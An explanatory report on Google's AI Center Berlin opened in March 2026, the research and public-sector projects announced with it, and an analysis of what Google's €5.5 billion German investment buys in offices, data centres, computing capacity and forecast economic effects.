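# Google's AI centre in Berlin and its €5.5 billion investment in Germany

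## What did Google open in Berlin in March 2026?

On 5 March 2026, Google opened the Google AI Center Berlin, a set of converted floors in its Berlin office with space for research teams, demonstrations of new technology and events about artificial intelligence. The office is at Tucholskystraße 2 in the city centre, beside the Spree and near the Museum Island, in a historic complex called the Gropius ensemble. The centre is part of Google's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest €5.5 billion in Germany from 2026 to 2029, in data centres near Frankfurt as well as in offices.

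Two federal ministers came to the opening, Karsten Wildberger (digital affairs) and Dorothee Bär (research), as did the mayor of Berlin, Kai Wegner. The fullest guest list is in *Google Opens AI Center in Berlin and Supports AI Projects*, published by Helmholtz Munich, a biomedical research centre. Fabian Theis, a computational biologist at Helmholtz Munich, spoke about joint work with Google. Philipp Justus, who runs Google's German business, presented the AI centre. Jakob Uszkoreit also attended. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design that most of today's language models use.

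Google describes the centre mainly as a meeting place. Yossi Matias, the head of Google Research, wrote in the company's opening statement that researchers and developers from three Google units would meet people from science, business and politics there (Matias, *We’re opening the Google AI Center Berlin as a hub for researchers*, 2026).

Dawn's *Google opens AI centre as Berlin defends reliance on US tech* (2026) reports that Justus described the centre in much the same way, as a place for exchange with academics, policymakers and companies that use AI. *Google eröffnet AI Center in Berlin* (2026), in the business magazine Berlinboxx, goes further and calls it a new centre of global AI development, where teams from the three units will work together on applications. One floor is for research teams, so some research will take place there. But Matias gave no number of researchers and no separate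 budget, and without those figures the magazine's description is hard to support.

The three units, and a fourth part of Google that paid for some of the projects announced that day, do different things:

- Google DeepMind develops Gemini, the family of AI models at the heart of Google's AI products.
- Google Research, which Matias leads, is a wider research organisation. Its subjects include science and health care.
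- Google Cloud rents out computing power, storage and software, including access to Gemini, to businesses and public bodies.
- Google.org is the company's charitable arm and gives grants.

None of them has its headquarters in Berlin. Researchers there can contribute to Gemini, but the people who direct it work elsewhere, and since the opening Google has concentrated more of its AI leadership in California. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging Google Brain in Mountain View with DeepMind in London. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), the split between continents slowed decisions and frustrated researchers on both sides. By August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to Mountain View that year, was running Google's AI research and operations. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and longtime chief executive,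 had become chairman and stayed in London.

### The rooms and what Google showed in them

Invest in Berlin's *Google AI Center Berlin* (2026) is a summary of Google's press release by the city's business promotion service. The centre has a research floor, a demonstration area, a "TechTalk" space for up to 80 guests and five event rooms. Google expects to hold around 200 events a year there. Berlinboxx gives the figure as "up to" 200, so it is best treated as a plan.

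Google Beam, a video-conferencing system that shows the other person in three dimensions, drew the most attention at the opening. A reporter tried it for heise's *Exchange and 3D video conferencing*. Each caller sits in a cabin in front of a large screen with six cameras in its frame. AI software combines the six views into one 3D image, which appears on the screen in the other cabin. When the callers high-five, the other person's hand turns blue at the moment of virtual contact. The reporter found the effect both surreal and real, and noticed that the outline of the hair stayed sharp, whereas it tends to flicker in ordinary video calls with an artificial background.

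A cabin costs €25,000, and a call needs two, so the minimum order is €50,000. No more than three people can take part in a call. Google planned to start selling the system in Germany in 2026.

The Beam cabins were temporary. A team had brought the equipment from the United States, and heise reported that the team would soon dismantle the test station, along with several other stations from the opening. At one of these, the retailer Otto showed how Gemini helps customers of its shopping app choose products. Another presented work by the Düsseldorf fire service, which had used Google's help to calculate locations and routes for its emergency response. There were also photo booths and puzzles about faked images. The Technical University of Munich and Helmholtz Munich presented AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. The demonstration area remains, but visitors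 now probably won't find the exhibits described in the March reports.

Scientists on the day's first panel agreed that AI would advance research and that science would need new ways of dealing with the results. Alena Buyx of the Technical University of Munich compared AI to surgery. Doctors once had to cut patients open for every operation, she said, but now often have gentler procedures. Because those procedures sometimes fall short, every surgeon must still know how to open a patient, quickly if need be.

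### Offices, not a data centre

Previews of the centre might have led readers to expect something quite different. Shortly before the opening, Germany's digital ministry told the news agency AFP that the centre would bring together cloud computing and data infrastructure, "AI development" operations and a space where start-ups and research centres could cooperate, according to The Local's *Google opens Berlin centre for 'AI development'*.

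The last part of that answer fits what Google opened, and the middle part may fit too, since one floor is for research teams. The first part does not fit. Neither heise nor AFP's own report from the day, which Dawn printed, mentions servers. heise describes converted parts of an office building, and AFP lists a demonstration space, the research floor and an event area.

Google had announced most of this four months earlier, in November 2025. Google Cloud's *Google Announces €5.5 Billion Investment in Germany, including AI Infrastructure, through 2029* (2025) mentions the Berlin project in one sentence near the end, after the data centres and the larger office project in Munich. Google was converting former digital studios in Berlin into three additional floors, with meeting rooms, a TechTalk conference room facing the Spree and a new demo space. The announcement did not use the name "AI Center",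 as AFP pointed out in its preview, or mention a research floor. Otherwise the plan closely matches what opened in March, which means Google presented a previously announced office extension as an AI centre.

The ministry may have been thinking of the whole investment programme, which does include cloud infrastructure in Hesse, some 400 kilometres from Tucholskystraße. Google is building a data centre at Dietzenbach, near Frankfurt, and is putting more money into the one it opened at Hanau in 2023. DW's November report on the programme listed a new data centre near Frankfurt separately from the expansions of existing sites in Munich, Frankfurt and Berlin.

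A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Cloud providers group data centres into cloud regions, which are geographical areas where they offer computing and storage from one or more data centres. Customers can choose a nearby region to cut delays, or one in a particular country to keep their data there. Google counted 42 cloud regions worldwide in November 2025. Germany has two, in Hesse and Berlin-Brandenburg, according to Braun's *Google Plans to Invest $6.4 Billion in German Data Centers*. Google therefore offers cloud computing from the Berlin area, but not from the new centre.

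Braun calls Google a "hyperscaler", one of the few companies that run cloud computing on a world scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three are American, so digital sovereignty comes up whenever one of them invests in Germany. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, a firm or a person to choose, control and replace the digital technology they depend on. Wildberger himself raised it at the opening.

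The kind of building Google opened matters a good deal for that debate. A data centre holds customers' data and runs their software, which raises the questions of who can read the data and who can switch the service off. A floor of meeting rooms doesn't directly raise either question, and any influence it has comes through the people who meet there and the products they later use.

### Google in Berlin before the centre

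Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opened the Tucholskystraße office in January 2019, in a building that had once housed a telegraph office. Google said at the time that the office covered 8,500 square metres on four floors and had desks for 300 employees. They worked in cloud services, marketing, sales, policy, the Google Play app store, YouTube and the company's start-up programme, with no research team listed. The head of the site, Annette Kroeber-Riel, was also Google's head of policy. The opening party drew a similar crowd to the one in 2026, including the mayor at the time and Dorothee Bär, then minister of state for digitalisation.

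Google did do AI research in Berlin in those years. Rise of AI's *Jakob Uszkoreit*, a conference speaker profile, describes Uszkoreit as the leader of a new Google Brain team in the city, working on neural network architecture. Google now speaks of a decade of commitment to AI research in Berlin, and Invest in Berlin adds that local researchers co-wrote the Transformer paper and contributed to Gemini. The 2019 staff list doesn't mention research, so the team was probably small then or worked at another address.

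The office hosted technical events well before March 2026. In 2024 the Hasso Plattner Institute (HPI) in Potsdam took its computer science students there to hear staff from DeepMind, the Chrome browser group and local teams. On 25 February 2026, eight days before the opening, GDG Cloud Berlin, a group of volunteer developers, held an evening workshop there on how to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps on their own. The listing for *Hands-on with Agent Development Kit (ADK) @ Google Office* shows 281 sign-ups, more than three times the capacity of the new TechTalk room, though not everyone who signs up attends. The centre has given Google more rooms for such events and a name under which to hold them.

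### Who can use it, and what it has hosted

Google's contact page for the centre lists three regular formats: workshops in an "AI Academy", hackathons (events at which teams build software within a time limit) and debates in an "AI Forum". The page is for people who develop products or run start-ups and want direct access to Gemini and Google's tools for building with it, and for people who want to talk to experts from Google and its scientific partners, hold an AI event at the centre or listen to a discussion. All of them have to email first. The page lists no opening hours, fees or criteria for choosing among requests.

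Organisers announced at least five events at the address between March and June 2026. The first, Google Cloud's *CTO Connect with DeepMind*, took place five days after the opening. It was an invitation-only morning for chief technology officers of start-ups, with a briefing on new Google models, a demonstration and individual consultations. A week later, on 17 March, Google Cloud held a developer day with talks and practical sessions on building AI agents, for which people could register. On 29 April, Google Cloud held *The Founder’s Story Berlin* for start-up founders, with a talk from Google DeepMind, an overview of what Google Cloud offers young companies, an investor's keynote and a panel of founders.

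These three events taught people to build with Google's products and were at least partly sales work. The other two had outside organisers and a broader subject. On 16 April eco, the association of the German internet industry, invited executives to an evening on AI in vehicles, with speakers from Google, Uber and the Deutsche Telekom subsidiary T-Systems. The 30 places were first come, first served.

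The Better World Summit on 23 June had the largest programme. Google held it with LSE Generate, the entrepreneurship centre of the London School of Economics. LSE put awkward questions on the agenda, including who is accountable when AI systems fail, and planned a session on surveillance and free speech. The speakers included Slav Petrov, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, and the head of Google.org for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. LSE Generate expected founders, investors, academics, officials and students to attend, and the event had a waiting list.

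Only the summit's organisers named the AI Center as their venue. The other four events were announced at the street address or "Google Berlin", so they may have taken place in older parts of the office. At 200 events a year, Google would have held about 150 by early December, but many company events are never listed publicly, and five are far too few to test that figure. They do give some idea of the visitors, who were mostly founders, developers and executives, with some academics and students at the summit.

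Google still holds some Berlin events away from Tucholskystraße. On 14 October, Google Cloud held *AI Live + Labs Berlin*, a day of talks and practical sessions for business leaders and developers, on Karl-Marx-Straße in the south-east of the city.

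## Which research and public projects come with the centre?

At the opening, Google presented work with three German partners: the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Helmholtz Munich and CityLAB Berlin, the city's public innovation lab. The two Munich institutions are developing AI models of human cells and tests for medical AI. CityLAB is working on an assistant for people applying for a welfare benefit. Little of this work seems to require the new floors in Tucholskystraße, since the Munich researchers are some 500 kilometres away and CityLAB has its own premises at the former Tempelhof airport.

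### What the $2 million covers

Matias described the Munich agreement as a long-term research partnership that builds on an existing collaboration, but gave no budget or end date. The only published sum comes from Helmholtz Munich, which reported that Google.org had chosen two projects involving Fabian Theis and Daniel Rückert, a professor at TUM, through its AI for Science fund. Helmholtz Munich said Google.org picked twelve winners worldwide and gave the funding as "a total of two million US dollars". It is unclear whether that total covers the two projects or all twelve.

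The $2 million is almost certainly Munich's share of Google's AI for Science fund, not the total for all twelve recipients. Google's *We’re announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund* puts the fund at $20 million, an average of about $1.7 million for each recipient.

It is less clear how many projects the grant pays for. Google lists one award to TUM, for a "multiscale foundation model" that links individual cells to whole organs, so that doctors can simulate the course of a disease and try out treatments on a computer. *Daniel Rückert and Fabian Theis Awarded Google.org AI for Science Grant* (2026), a notice from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, also describes a single joint project. Helmholtz Munich names two, "Single Cell Foundation Models" under Theis and "NextGen Health GenAI Benchmarks" under Rückert. The single-cell work fits easily into the model Google describes,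 but the benchmarks fit less well, and Google.org may be paying for them separately. Most likely, the two professors share one award of $2 million, but nobody has published how they divide it.

The MCML notice dates from 5 February, a month before the opening. Google had already announced the project when it presented it in March, as it had with the office extension.

The Helmholtz Association, the national research organisation to which Helmholtz Munich belongs, also backs research of this kind. It chose VirtualCell, a project that applies foundation models to single-cell biology, for its own foundation model programme, and Helmholtz Munich has a key role in the project. If Theis's group produces a successful model, it may be hard to tell how much of it was due to Google's funding.

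### How a single-cell foundation model learns

Almost every cell in the body carries the same genes, but a liver cell uses a different set of them from a nerve cell. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, and laboratories can count those copies in individual cells. The counts form a huge table with a row for each cell and a column for each of roughly 20,000 genes. Many of the counts are zero, partly because the method misses much of the RNA.

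A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. With single cells, the training usually goes like this:

1. Researchers collect tables from many experiments, often covering millions of cells, and adjust the counts because some experiments capture more RNA than others.
2. They turn each cell into something like a sentence. The genes take the place of words, and each gene comes with its level of activity or its rank among the cell's most active genes.
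3. They hide some of the values, and the model predicts them from the rest. The training software compares each prediction with the real value and slightly adjusts the model to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the cells by hand.
4. Over many rounds, the model picks up which genes tend to rise and fall together. It can then convert any cell into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar cells get similar lists.
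5. Researchers train the model further for a particular task, with a smaller set of data made for that purpose.

One such task is to sort cells by type or tell healthy cells from diseased ones. Berlinboxx mentions new possibilities in cancer diagnostics, which would probably depend on this kind of sorting.

Predicting how a cell responds to a change, which biologists call a perturbation, is harder. If a laboratory switches off one gene, for example, the model must predict which other genes become more or less active, and by how much. Biologists can find this out by experiment, but there are thousands of genes and far more pairs of genes, and the results can differ between cell types. A reliable model would let them try the changes on a computer first and run laboratory experiments only on the promising ones. The Munich plan to simulate diseases and test treatments digitally needs this second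 ability, because a treatment is itself a change to the cell.

### Tests against simple baselines

Researchers judge whether a complex model is worth having by comparing it with a baseline, a method so simple that any useful model should beat it. Two baselines are common here, and neither contains any knowledge of biology. The mean baseline ignores which gene the laboratory changed and always predicts the average response from the training data. The additive baseline, used for experiments that change two genes at once, adds up the effects of changing each gene alone. If switching off gene A raises the activity of a third gene by two units and switching off gene B raises it by one, the additive baseline predicts a rise of three units if both are switched off.

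Foundation models have struggled to beat the simple baselines. In 2025 Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five single-cell foundation models, including the widely used scGPT and Geneformer, and two other AI models built for this task. None consistently beat the baselines on data from three sets of laboratory experiments, according to the summary in *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026). The same summary mentions PertEval-scFM, another 2025 benchmark, in which the foundation models brought only limited improvement when the test data differed from the training data.

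Researchers were still citing these results in November 2026. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) starts from the premise that the models don't consistently outperform simpler methods, though it relies on the earlier tests for this. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) presents a newer method called COMPASS, which splits the effect of a gene change into a part that all cell lines share and a part specific to each line (a cell line is a population of cells that laboratories keep growing). COMPASS predicted responses in unfamiliar cell lines better than scGPT and two other AI models did.

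The same paper describes a test of the reverse problem, working out what caused a change in a cell. Three models built to predict effects, including scGPT, did little better than chance. This is a concern for Theis's project in Munich, which is meant to investigate the mechanisms of disease and so has to find causes.

*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (July 2026) found that the models that organised unchanged cells well were not necessarily the best at predicting how cells would respond. No design performed best on every dataset and measure. Two of the stronger performers on some measures, GenePT-w and scELMo, represent genes with numbers that a language model derived from text. This suggests that, for some purposes, what people have written about a gene may be as useful as millions of cell measurements.

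*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) offers an explanation. The embeddings of foundation models retain little information about the particular gene change, so a predictor that starts from them has little information about it to use. This makes sense because the models learn by filling in hidden values, which depend mostly on the type of cell, and the effect of a single gene is often small by comparison. Most genes also barely react to a given change. A model can therefore reproduce the overall state of a cell quite accurately while missing the few genes that do react.

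Some results are more encouraging. *CellMSA* (September 2026) presents a model whose predictions matched real responses more closely than the alternatives did in a test with four human cell lines and 100 gene changes. The alternatives were two other AI models and the unprocessed gene-activity data, all connected to the same prediction module. But the test included neither the mean nor the additive baseline, so it doesn't address the 2025 criticism. The additive baseline also fails when two genes interact, for example when either can do the other's job and the cell is harmed only if both are off. *What Makes a Representation Good* reports that a specialised model, PerturbedVAE, preserved the differences between individual cells better than simple addition did.

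None of these papers tests the model that Google.org is funding in Munich, and that project doesn't seem to have published results yet. When it does, outsiders can use these papers to judge the model. A model meant to simulate treatments should first beat the additive and mean baselines on gene changes and cell types that were absent from its training data.

### Rückert's benchmarks for medical AI

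Rückert's project evaluates AI systems that other people have built. Helmholtz Munich says the project will develop strict evaluation standards for generative AI in health care, to help ensure that such systems are reliable and safe for clinics to use. According to *Google supports Fabian Theis’ AI projects and opens an AI center*, a version of the same press release from the German Centre for Cardiovascular Research (DZHK), Theis and Rückert are developing the benchmarks together. Neither version lists the tasks, patient data or scoring rules, and there is no sign yet of a finished benchmark.

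There is a clear case for stricter standards, though. Developers have often tested medical AI with questions from doctors' exams. A typical question describes a patient in one paragraph and offers four or five answers, one of them correct. Whoever wrote the question has already done much of the doctor's work by choosing which facts to include. A real patient may mention the decisive symptom last, or only when asked, and their file may be full of old, irrelevant results.

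Exam scoring also counts all mistakes equally. A system that gets 95 of 100 questions right could have made five harmless errors or sent five people with heart attacks home. If the questions are public, the model may have seen them during training, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

Generative systems are also harder to test because they write free text, and much of their likely work in a hospital has no single correct answer. For a system that summarises a patient's file for the next doctor, a useful test would check whether the summary leaves out an allergy, invents a diagnosis or changes a dose, and would weight errors by the harm they could do. It would also check whether the system gives the same advice when the question is worded differently, prompts for missing information, and works as well for patients at another hospital. Doctors have to judge the answers, so such tests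 take longer and cost more than marking multiple-choice questions, and grant money may help most here.

### The CityLAB assistant for basic income support

The Berlin project is called Beyond Forms. Google.org is giving it $1 million and, for six months, a team of Google employees skilled in programming, design and project management. Invest in Berlin calls this Germany's first Google.org Fellowship and says the aim is to simplify access to "basic pension benefits" for seniors. The benefit is *Grundsicherung*, or basic income support, which is social assistance rather than a pension. It is for people of retirement age and those whose ability to work is permanently reduced. Many recipients have a pension but can't live on it.

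Mohr and Witt (2026) report in *Don't be afraid of the application*, a post on CityLAB's blog, that about 97,000 people in Berlin received the benefit in the previous year, but by one estimate only about 60% of those entitled to it apply. If that estimate holds for Berlin, some 65,000 people there are going without money they could claim. Mohr and Witt blame this partly on the long and complicated application. Recipients have to reapply every twelve months.

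The form shows what they mean. The Deutscher Verein's *Antrag auf Grundsicherung* (2021), a template that the city of Bielefeld has published, runs to 19 pages. Applicants have to state whether they have a legal guardian (and if so, attach a copy of the guardian's certificate), whether they live in a care home or special housing, and where they lived before. Berlin's form may differ, but it has to collect much the same information, which is no easier to provide on a screen.

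CityLAB Berlin wants to replace benefit application forms with a conversation. Its project page, *Beyond Forms*, describes an AI agent that would guide people through an application or fill it in for them, and could suggest other benefits that suit their situation. The team is considering chatbots, speech and image recognition, and software that reads documents. For example, a pensioner might answer questions aloud and photograph a pension notice, and the agent would enter the figures in the right fields. The welfare office would get a more complete application and spend less time asking for missing papers.

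The team and the city's department for labour and social affairs are also studying how applicants and caseworkers deal with the current process. Mohr and Witt write that the researchers sit and watch because people who carry out a routine every day no longer think to mention some of its steps. They don't name Beyond Forms in their post and may be describing a parallel effort, but it concerns the same benefit and department.

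Applicants would hand over details of their income, health and housing. CityLAB Berlin (2026) says in its press release that the project will use sovereign cloud infrastructure, meaning a cloud service with added limits on who can access the data or stop the service. The press release doesn't name the provider or the AI model that will run the agent.

CityLAB apparently hasn't made the promised open-source release yet, but it isn't late. It plans to publish the documented results as open source by the end of 2027, so that other cities can use them. It expected a prototype by the middle of 2026, and that date has passed. In late March Mohr and Witt were still describing the research phase. CityLAB Berlin's *CityLAB Newsletter* (2026), from April, announced that the lab's director, Benjamin Seibel, would speak at a conference in May about how AI could simplify applications for benefits, but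 mentioned no prototype. Nothing more recent seems to be public about the prototype or how often the agent makes mistakes. A misread pension notice could leave people who live on this benefit with too little money or a demand for repayment.

CityLAB has a good record with this sort of software. Its open-source assistant for officials, BärGPT, had more than 14,000 users in public administration by April. According to *New year, new topics* (Gralki, 2026), it runs on sovereign cloud infrastructure from GovTech Germany. But BärGPT helps people who work with official documents every day, while Beyond Forms is for people who may find any official letter frightening. CityLAB says only that individual components of Beyond Forms could gradually become practical services.

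### How much frontier research happens in Berlin?

The projects so far apply AI to medicine and public administration. There is little evidence of frontier research (work on the most capable general AI models) in Berlin.

Invest in Berlin bases the city's claim on the Transformer paper and Gemini. The paper's link to Berlin is Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its eight authors, who led a team there, but that doesn't mean the Transformer was developed in the city. Hundreds of people have contributed to Gemini, and Invest in Berlin doesn't say what the Berlin researchers did.

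heise called Uszkoreit "a Google researcher" in its report of the opening. He left Google in 2021 to co-found Inceptive, a biotechnology company that uses AI to design RNA molecules for medicines. He may have returned since, but no other report of the opening confirms it, and heise may simply have described his old job. His presence at the opening is therefore weak evidence of what Google does in Berlin today.

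Philipp Justus said at the opening that Google had "a whole range of outstanding researchers" working on AI in Berlin, Dawn reported. He gave no number, and none appears in other sources. The office's staff figure from 2019 is too old to help. DFKI's *AI for the cloud*, an announcement by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, puts Google's staff in Germany at more than 2,500, but that figure is from 2024 or earlier and includes every kind of job, in Hamburg, Munich and Frankfurt as well as Berlin.

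Recent papers would be better evidence, but neither Google nor Invest in Berlin names any by researchers in the city. Publication lists don't help much, because Google's authors often give their unit but not their location. Berlin may well have a strong group, perhaps a few dozen people, that outsiders can't identify. But if Google had put a major model team there, it would have had every reason to mention it on 5 March.

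The changes of August 2026 make such a team less likely. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reports that responsibility for Gemini went with Koray Kavukcuoglu when he moved to California. He now answers directly to Sundar Pichai. According to The Straits Times, Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important project on AI for programming, also moved there from Britain. Google was trying to catch up with its rivals, and the most powerful version of its main model was months late.

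Google is bringing its leaders together in California, so it is unlikely to give its smaller Berlin office responsibility for a frontier model. London has lost the day-to-day direction of Gemini, which Berlin never had, even though London has a new office and Google says it remains an important hub.

Google is still offering European scientists its finished tools. On 14 October 2026, at an AI summit in Dublin, it promised access for up to 200 researchers, together with a shared pool of $3 million in credit for cloud computing. The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026) lists five tools:

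- AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of proteins and how they bind to other molecules.
- AlphaGenome predicts what a change in DNA will do.
- AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms.
- WeatherNext forecasts the weather.
- AlphaEarth Foundations turns satellite images and other observations into maps.

The European Commission, not Google, will choose the researchers. They will come from those already supported by RAISE, an EU programme for AI in science, according to trend.at's *Google stellt seine KI europäischen Forschern zur Verfügung* (2026). Neither report mentions the Berlin centre or a quota for Germany.

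If all 200 places are filled and the credit is shared equally, it comes to $15,000 each. That would pay for a good deal of work with existing models, such as predicting protein structures for a study, but not for nearly enough computing to train a frontier model. For many laboratories, access to the tools may be worth more than the credit. The scientists will use Google's models, but Google will still decide in California what to build next.

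## What does the €5.5 billion pay for, and what will it add to the economy?

Most of the €5.5 billion will probably go into two data centres in Hesse, although Google has not published how it divides the money. Google Cloud listed these projects in its announcement of 11 November 2025:

- In Dietzenbach, Google is building a new data centre that will pass its waste heat to the local heating network.
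- In Hanau, it is putting more money into the data centre it opened in 2023.
- In Munich, it is renovating a historic building, the Arnulfpost, as a development centre with 30,000 square metres of office space for up to 2,000 employees.
- In Frankfurt, it has moved into the 24th floor of an office tower, with a conference room for up to 100 guests.
- In Berlin, it has converted the three floors that became the AI centre.
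- For its electricity, it has extended a contract with the French utility Engie to 2030. Engie assembles a supply from wind, solar and storage.
- For training in digital skills, it is working with a school and two foundations in Hanau. It is also paying to enlarge a protected wetland in Hesse.

Google did not say how much would go to data centres and how much to offices when it announced the investment (Oladimeji, 2025, *Google to Invest €5.5bn in Data Centers in Germany*), and it doesn't seem to have said since. A rough calculation suggests that the offices account for a small part of the total. At €10,000 per square metre, a high estimate for a renovation, the Munich building would cost €300 million, or about 5% of the programme. The Berlin and Frankfurt projects are much smaller.

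It isn't certain what Google counts as investment. Its announcement opens with "infrastructure and offices", but further down Philipp Justus, the head of Google's German business, adds carbon-free energy and training. The training probably costs little. Energy could be a significant share of the total, because data centres run day and night. If the €5.5 billion includes years of electricity purchases, less is left for buildings and servers.

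No public money is involved, according to heise online's *5.5 billion euros*, a report from the press conference. Two months earlier, however, in a submission to the federal digital ministry, Google (2025) asked for a lower electricity tax for data centres and access to the reduced electricity price planned for industry. It also asked for a replacement for a discount on grid charges that ends in late 2028, because it expects its charges to jump from 2029, the programme's last year. If the government grants these requests, taxpayers or other electricity customers will pay part of the sites' running costs.

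### How much of it is new?

Most of the projects were older than the €5.5 billion total, which Google announced in November 2025. Google announced the Dietzenbach project in the last quarter of 2022 and construction began in the second quarter of 2024, according to World Construction Network. When Google held its press conference, the mayor of Dietzenbach said that the excavators were already at work. Google had already moved into the extra floor in Frankfurt and planned to finish the Munich building by the end of 2026, the first of the programme's four years.

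Some of the €5.5 billion may have been promised before. IW's *The digital factor* (2023), a study that Google commissioned, mentions a Google plan to invest €1 billion in Germany's digital infrastructure and green energy by 2030. Google hasn't said whether the €5.5 billion includes any unspent part of that sum. If it includes the full €1 billion, €4.5 billion is new.

Despite the early start at Dietzenbach, Google may still have had most of its spending there ahead of it, because servers go in last and usually cost more than the building in an AI data centre. Katherina Reiche, the federal economy minister, said Google's decision underscored that Germany was a top location for future investments. But Google had picked Dietzenbach three years earlier, under a different government, so the choice of site is weak evidence about conditions in 2025. The larger budget supports her view better.

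### Large for Germany, small for Google

Spread evenly over four years, the programme comes to almost €1.4 billion a year, or about $1.6 billion at the exchange rate in Reuters' *Google 5.5 bln eur investment plan will secure 9,000 jobs in Germany* (2025).

Google has never spent at this rate in Germany. In September 2025 it put its investment in German digital infrastructure since 2021 at over €1 billion, or a little more than €200 million a year. The new programme's annual spending is about six times that. The older figure is approximate, since Implement Consulting Group's *A greener and more digital Germany* (2023), another study for Google, gives about €1 billion for a different period, 2017 to 2022.

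The Straits Times reported in August 2026 that Google had pledged worldwide capital spending of up to $205 billion for that year. If the €5.5 billion for Germany is spread evenly over its four years, one year's share would be about 0.8% of that amount.

Google plans to invest $15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Google steckt 15 Mrd. Dollar in Malaysias Rechenzentren*. That is $7.5 billion a year, nearly five times the annual rate in Germany. Google (2026) announced a data centre at Kronstorf in Austria without giving a price, so the investment there can't be compared.

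Wolfgang Eppler, a technology researcher in Karlsruhe, called the German programme "a lot of money" but also "a drop in the ocean" compared with American plans of $500 billion (Kaufmann, 2025, *Why Google's data center plans spark concern in Germany*). Kaufmann also reports that the industry association Bitkom expected companies to invest about €12 billion in data centres in Germany in 2025. Even if Google spent none of its €1.4 billion a year on offices, it would be roughly a ninth of that total.

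### How much computing could it buy?

Two American sites give an idea of what the money could buy. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks large AI data centres. Its *Google Mesa* puts the Arizona site at $3.4 billion for 90 megawatts of IT power, the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Google Midlothian* puts the Texas site at $2.6 billion for 69 megawatts. Both work out at about $38 million per megawatt.

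At that price, €5.5 billion ($6.4 billion) would buy about 170 megawatts, slightly more than the two American sites have together. Epoch AI puts Mesa's computing power at the equivalent of 110,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and Midlothian's at 121,000. At the same cost per chip, the German investment would buy the equivalent of 200,000 to 300,000.

This calculation rests on several assumptions:

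- All the money goes into computing. This is certainly wrong, since some of it pays for offices. If a fifth goes elsewhere, the capacity falls to about 135 megawatts.
- Building costs in Hesse match those in Arizona and Texas.
- Epoch AI's costs include the chips and servers as well as the buildings, which seems likely at $38 million per megawatt.
- Google fills the German sites with the same mix of AI chips. Hanau and Dietzenbach also serve ordinary cloud customers, and ordinary servers generally cost less per megawatt. With more of those, the money would buy more megawatts but less computing power for AI.

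As an order-of-magnitude estimate, Google could add about as much computing in Germany as it has at one or two of its American AI sites.

### The forecast of €1 billion and 9,000 jobs

Google says the programme will add an average of €1.016 billion a year to German GDP and support about 9,000 jobs a year until 2029. It named no study in the announcement, and none with these figures seems to be public. Reuters quotes Justus as saying "we estimate", so the numbers are Google's own or come from someone working for it. The GDP forecast is given to the nearest million euros, but outsiders can't check it without the method.

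The 2023 study by Implement Consulting Group, a Danish consultancy, is the best guide to the method. Google was still using the firm in 2025, when *Growing the economy and opening new doors in Ireland* cited its research for similar claims about Ireland. That makes Implement a plausible source for the German forecast, but doesn't prove that the forecast came from the firm.

Implement divides the effects of Google's spending into three groups. Direct effects come from building, maintaining and running the sites. Indirect effects occur at suppliers, such as power companies and subcontractors. Induced effects occur when employees of Google and its suppliers spend their wages in shops and on services.

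Implement estimated the effects using input-output tables from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. These tables record how much each industry buys from the others. If Google pays a building firm €10 million, for example, the tables show how much of this a typical building firm would spend with its suppliers, and how much those suppliers would spend with theirs. Economists can then estimate how many workers each industry needs for its share. The figures for indirect and induced jobs therefore depend on industry averages rather than a count of workers at the suppliers.

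For 2022, Implement estimated about 2,100 direct, 1,350 indirect and 1,800 induced jobs, and a €550 million contribution to GDP. It relied on data from Google, which it did not independently verify.

The new forecast looks much like a scaled-up version of this result. It works out to €113,000 of GDP per supported job, compared with about €105,000 in 2022, and inflation could explain most of the difference. Justus also attributed the jobs to "classic multiplier effects" at suppliers, which is consistent with the forecast using the same approach.

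### What is left after deductions

Implement's €550 million is a gross figure. It includes what some of the builders, engineers and suppliers would have added to GDP through other work if Google had not invested. Implement assumed that this made up about two-thirds of the effect, which left a net gain of around €200 million.

Google did not mention any such deduction in November 2025. If the forecast is gross and the same proportion applies, the net gain is about €340 million and 3,000 jobs a year. The proportion is shaky because people can fill new jobs by leaving equally good ones, which adds no jobs to the economy overall. Implement justified it by saying that digital infrastructure creates stable, well-paid jobs that depend little on exports. The net effect could be below a third in a region with a shortage of electricians, and higher in a recession.

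A gross figure also leaves out the value of what other firms could have done with the land. Implement estimated that data centres occupied only about 1% of the industrial land around Frankfurt but accounted for about 10% of recent sales by volume. It considered Google's own effect on prices limited, but a firm that loses a plot to a data centre may build elsewhere or not at all.

Even the gross forecast is small compared with the German economy. IW puts Germany's gross value added, which is close to GDP, at €3.5 trillion in 2022. Google's €1.016 billion is 0.03% of that, and the economy has grown in money terms since. Statisticians regularly revise national GDP by more than 0.03%. Hesse's digital minister, Kristina Sinemus, called the investment a "GDP booster", which may be fair for Dietzenbach.

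The forecast adds up to about €4.1 billion of GDP over four years, less than the €5.5 billion Google intends to spend. This is plausible because much of the money will leave the country. When Google installs an imported server in Hesse, German investment and imports both rise by the price of the server, and the two cancel out in GDP. The money that stays in Germany mainly pays for the work of builders, engineers, suppliers and operating staff.

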